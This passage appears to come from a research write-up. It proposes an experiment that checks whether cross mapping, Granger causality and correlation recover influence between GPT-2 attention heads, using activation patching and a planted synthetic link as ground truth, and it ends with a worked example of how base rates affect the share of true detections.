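No one appears to have run the experiment proposed below, though it has partial precedents. *Reconfiguring motor circuits for a joint manual and BCI task* (2017) compares covariance, two forms of Granger causality and transfer entropy on simulated neurons with known connections. Transfer entropy identified the connections best. Liu and Chen's planted pathways show that researchers can add known mechanisms to real language models.

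GPT-2 small is a convenient choice because it has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 20,592 ordered pairs. On replay, the architecture divides them as follows:

| Pair | Number | Status on replay |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads in the same layer | 1,584 | No influence |
| From a higher layer to a lower one | 9,504 | No influence |
| From a lower layer to a higher one | 9,504 | Influence possible; patching measures its strength |

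The analyst would replay 200 passages of 500 tokens each and record the length of every attention head's output vector at each step. The analyst would build each delay vector from a single passage and look for its neighbours only in other passages.

**Real links.** For each head A, the analyst would replace its outputs with those from the same positions in another passage and rerun the text. The effect on a higher head B would be

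$$e_{A\to B} = \frac{\sqrt{\big\langle (B'(t) - B(t))^2 \big\rangle}}{\mathrm{sd}(B)}$$

where $B'$ is B's series in the altered run and the angle brackets denote an average over steps. Almost every lower head will have some effect on every higher one, so the analyst would need to set thresholds in advance, for example counting effects above 0.1 as links and effects below 0.01 as absent, and leaving out those in between. Replacing only half of A's output would show whether the effect grows with the dose.

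The architecture rules out 11,088 pairs, so these are true negatives and need no threshold. Patching should give zero for all of them, apart from rounding error, and checking this also tests the code.

**A planted link.** Patching measures natural links but cannot set their strength. To do that, the analyst would choose a lower head A and a higher head B with almost no natural link, and rescale B's output vector $b(t)$ during the replay:

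$$b'(t) = \big[1 + g\,\tilde a(t-k)\big]\,b(t)$$

Here $\tilde a$ is A's series, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and limited to values between −2 and 2. The strength is $g$ and the delay is $k$ steps. If $g = 0.2$ and A is one standard deviation above its mean, B's output becomes 20% longer. B has no influence on A.

Suppose the standard deviation of B's length is normally 30% of its mean, and A's values are unrelated to B's and to one another. The planted link would then have roughly these effects:

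| Strength $g$ | Share of B's variation due to A | Approximate skill in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 61% | 0.78 |

Cross-mapping skill is about the same in both directions because B has no memory of its own on replay. Ordinary cross mapping should therefore show a false link from B to A whenever it detects the real link from A to B. If it consistently detected only the real link, the argument from synchrony would be wrong for this case.

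The lagged version should do better when the delay $k$ is long. With 14-value delay vectors and $k = 20$, the usable lags run from −33 to −20 in the true direction and from 7 to 20 in the false one, so their signs differ. With $k = 1$, they run from −14 to −1 and from −12 to 1, and the test could easily fail because these ranges mostly overlap. Another version of the planted link should use $\tilde a^2$ in place of $\tilde a$, since plain correlation can miss a response that is similar for unusually high and unusually low values.

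**Temperature and periodicity.** The analyst would generate texts with GPT-2 at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, then replay them so that the true negatives remained valid. Low temperatures also produce loops, so periodicity needs a separate test. The texts for that test could range from a single list entry repeated exactly, through lists with increasingly varied wording, to ordinary prose.

Cross mapping, lagged cross mapping, Granger causality and plain correlation would all use the same recordings and the same kind of surrogate, which pairs A's series with B's series from a different passage. Plain correlation would compare values at the same step. Lagged cross mapping would count as detecting a link only if its best estimate came at a lag of zero or below.

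Granger's test would need a second version that includes A's current value, because influence up the residual stream happens within a single generation step. The analyst would choose all settings on half of the passages and calculate the results on the other half. The false-positive rate is the share of pairs with no real link that a method reports as linked, and power is the share of real links that it finds. The pairs are not independent, because many share a head and all share the same passages, so the margins of error should come from resampling heads and passages.

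Cross mapping should be tested on whether it ranks the 9,504 possible links in the same order as patching does, and whether it does so better than plain correlation. Rejecting influence from higher to lower layers would not show that cross mapping is useful, because the model's architecture already rules out that influence. The rank correlation of 0.72 for attribution graphs is a rough benchmark, although it concerns features instead of heads.

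### How many detections would be real

Even a method with good error rates can produce a mostly false list if real links are rare. Suppose an analyst tests 10,000 pairs, of which 1% are really linked, using a method with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate:

| | Detected | Not detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really linked | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not linked | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

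Only 80 of the 575 detections, or 14%, are real. For half the detections to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8%. If 10% of the pairs were linked, the original error rates would give 800 real detections and 450 false ones, so 64% would be real. The share of detections that are real therefore depends as much on the proportion of linked pairs as on the quality of the test. Patching a random sample of pairs can estimate that proportion.

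A shortlist like this would save no work on GPT-2's 144 heads, but it could save a great deal with millions of features. Suppose the analyst then tested the 575 detections with an intervention that had the same power and false-positive rate as the first test, and the two tests' errors were independent. About 64 real links and 25 false ones would remain, raising the share of real links from 14% to 72%.
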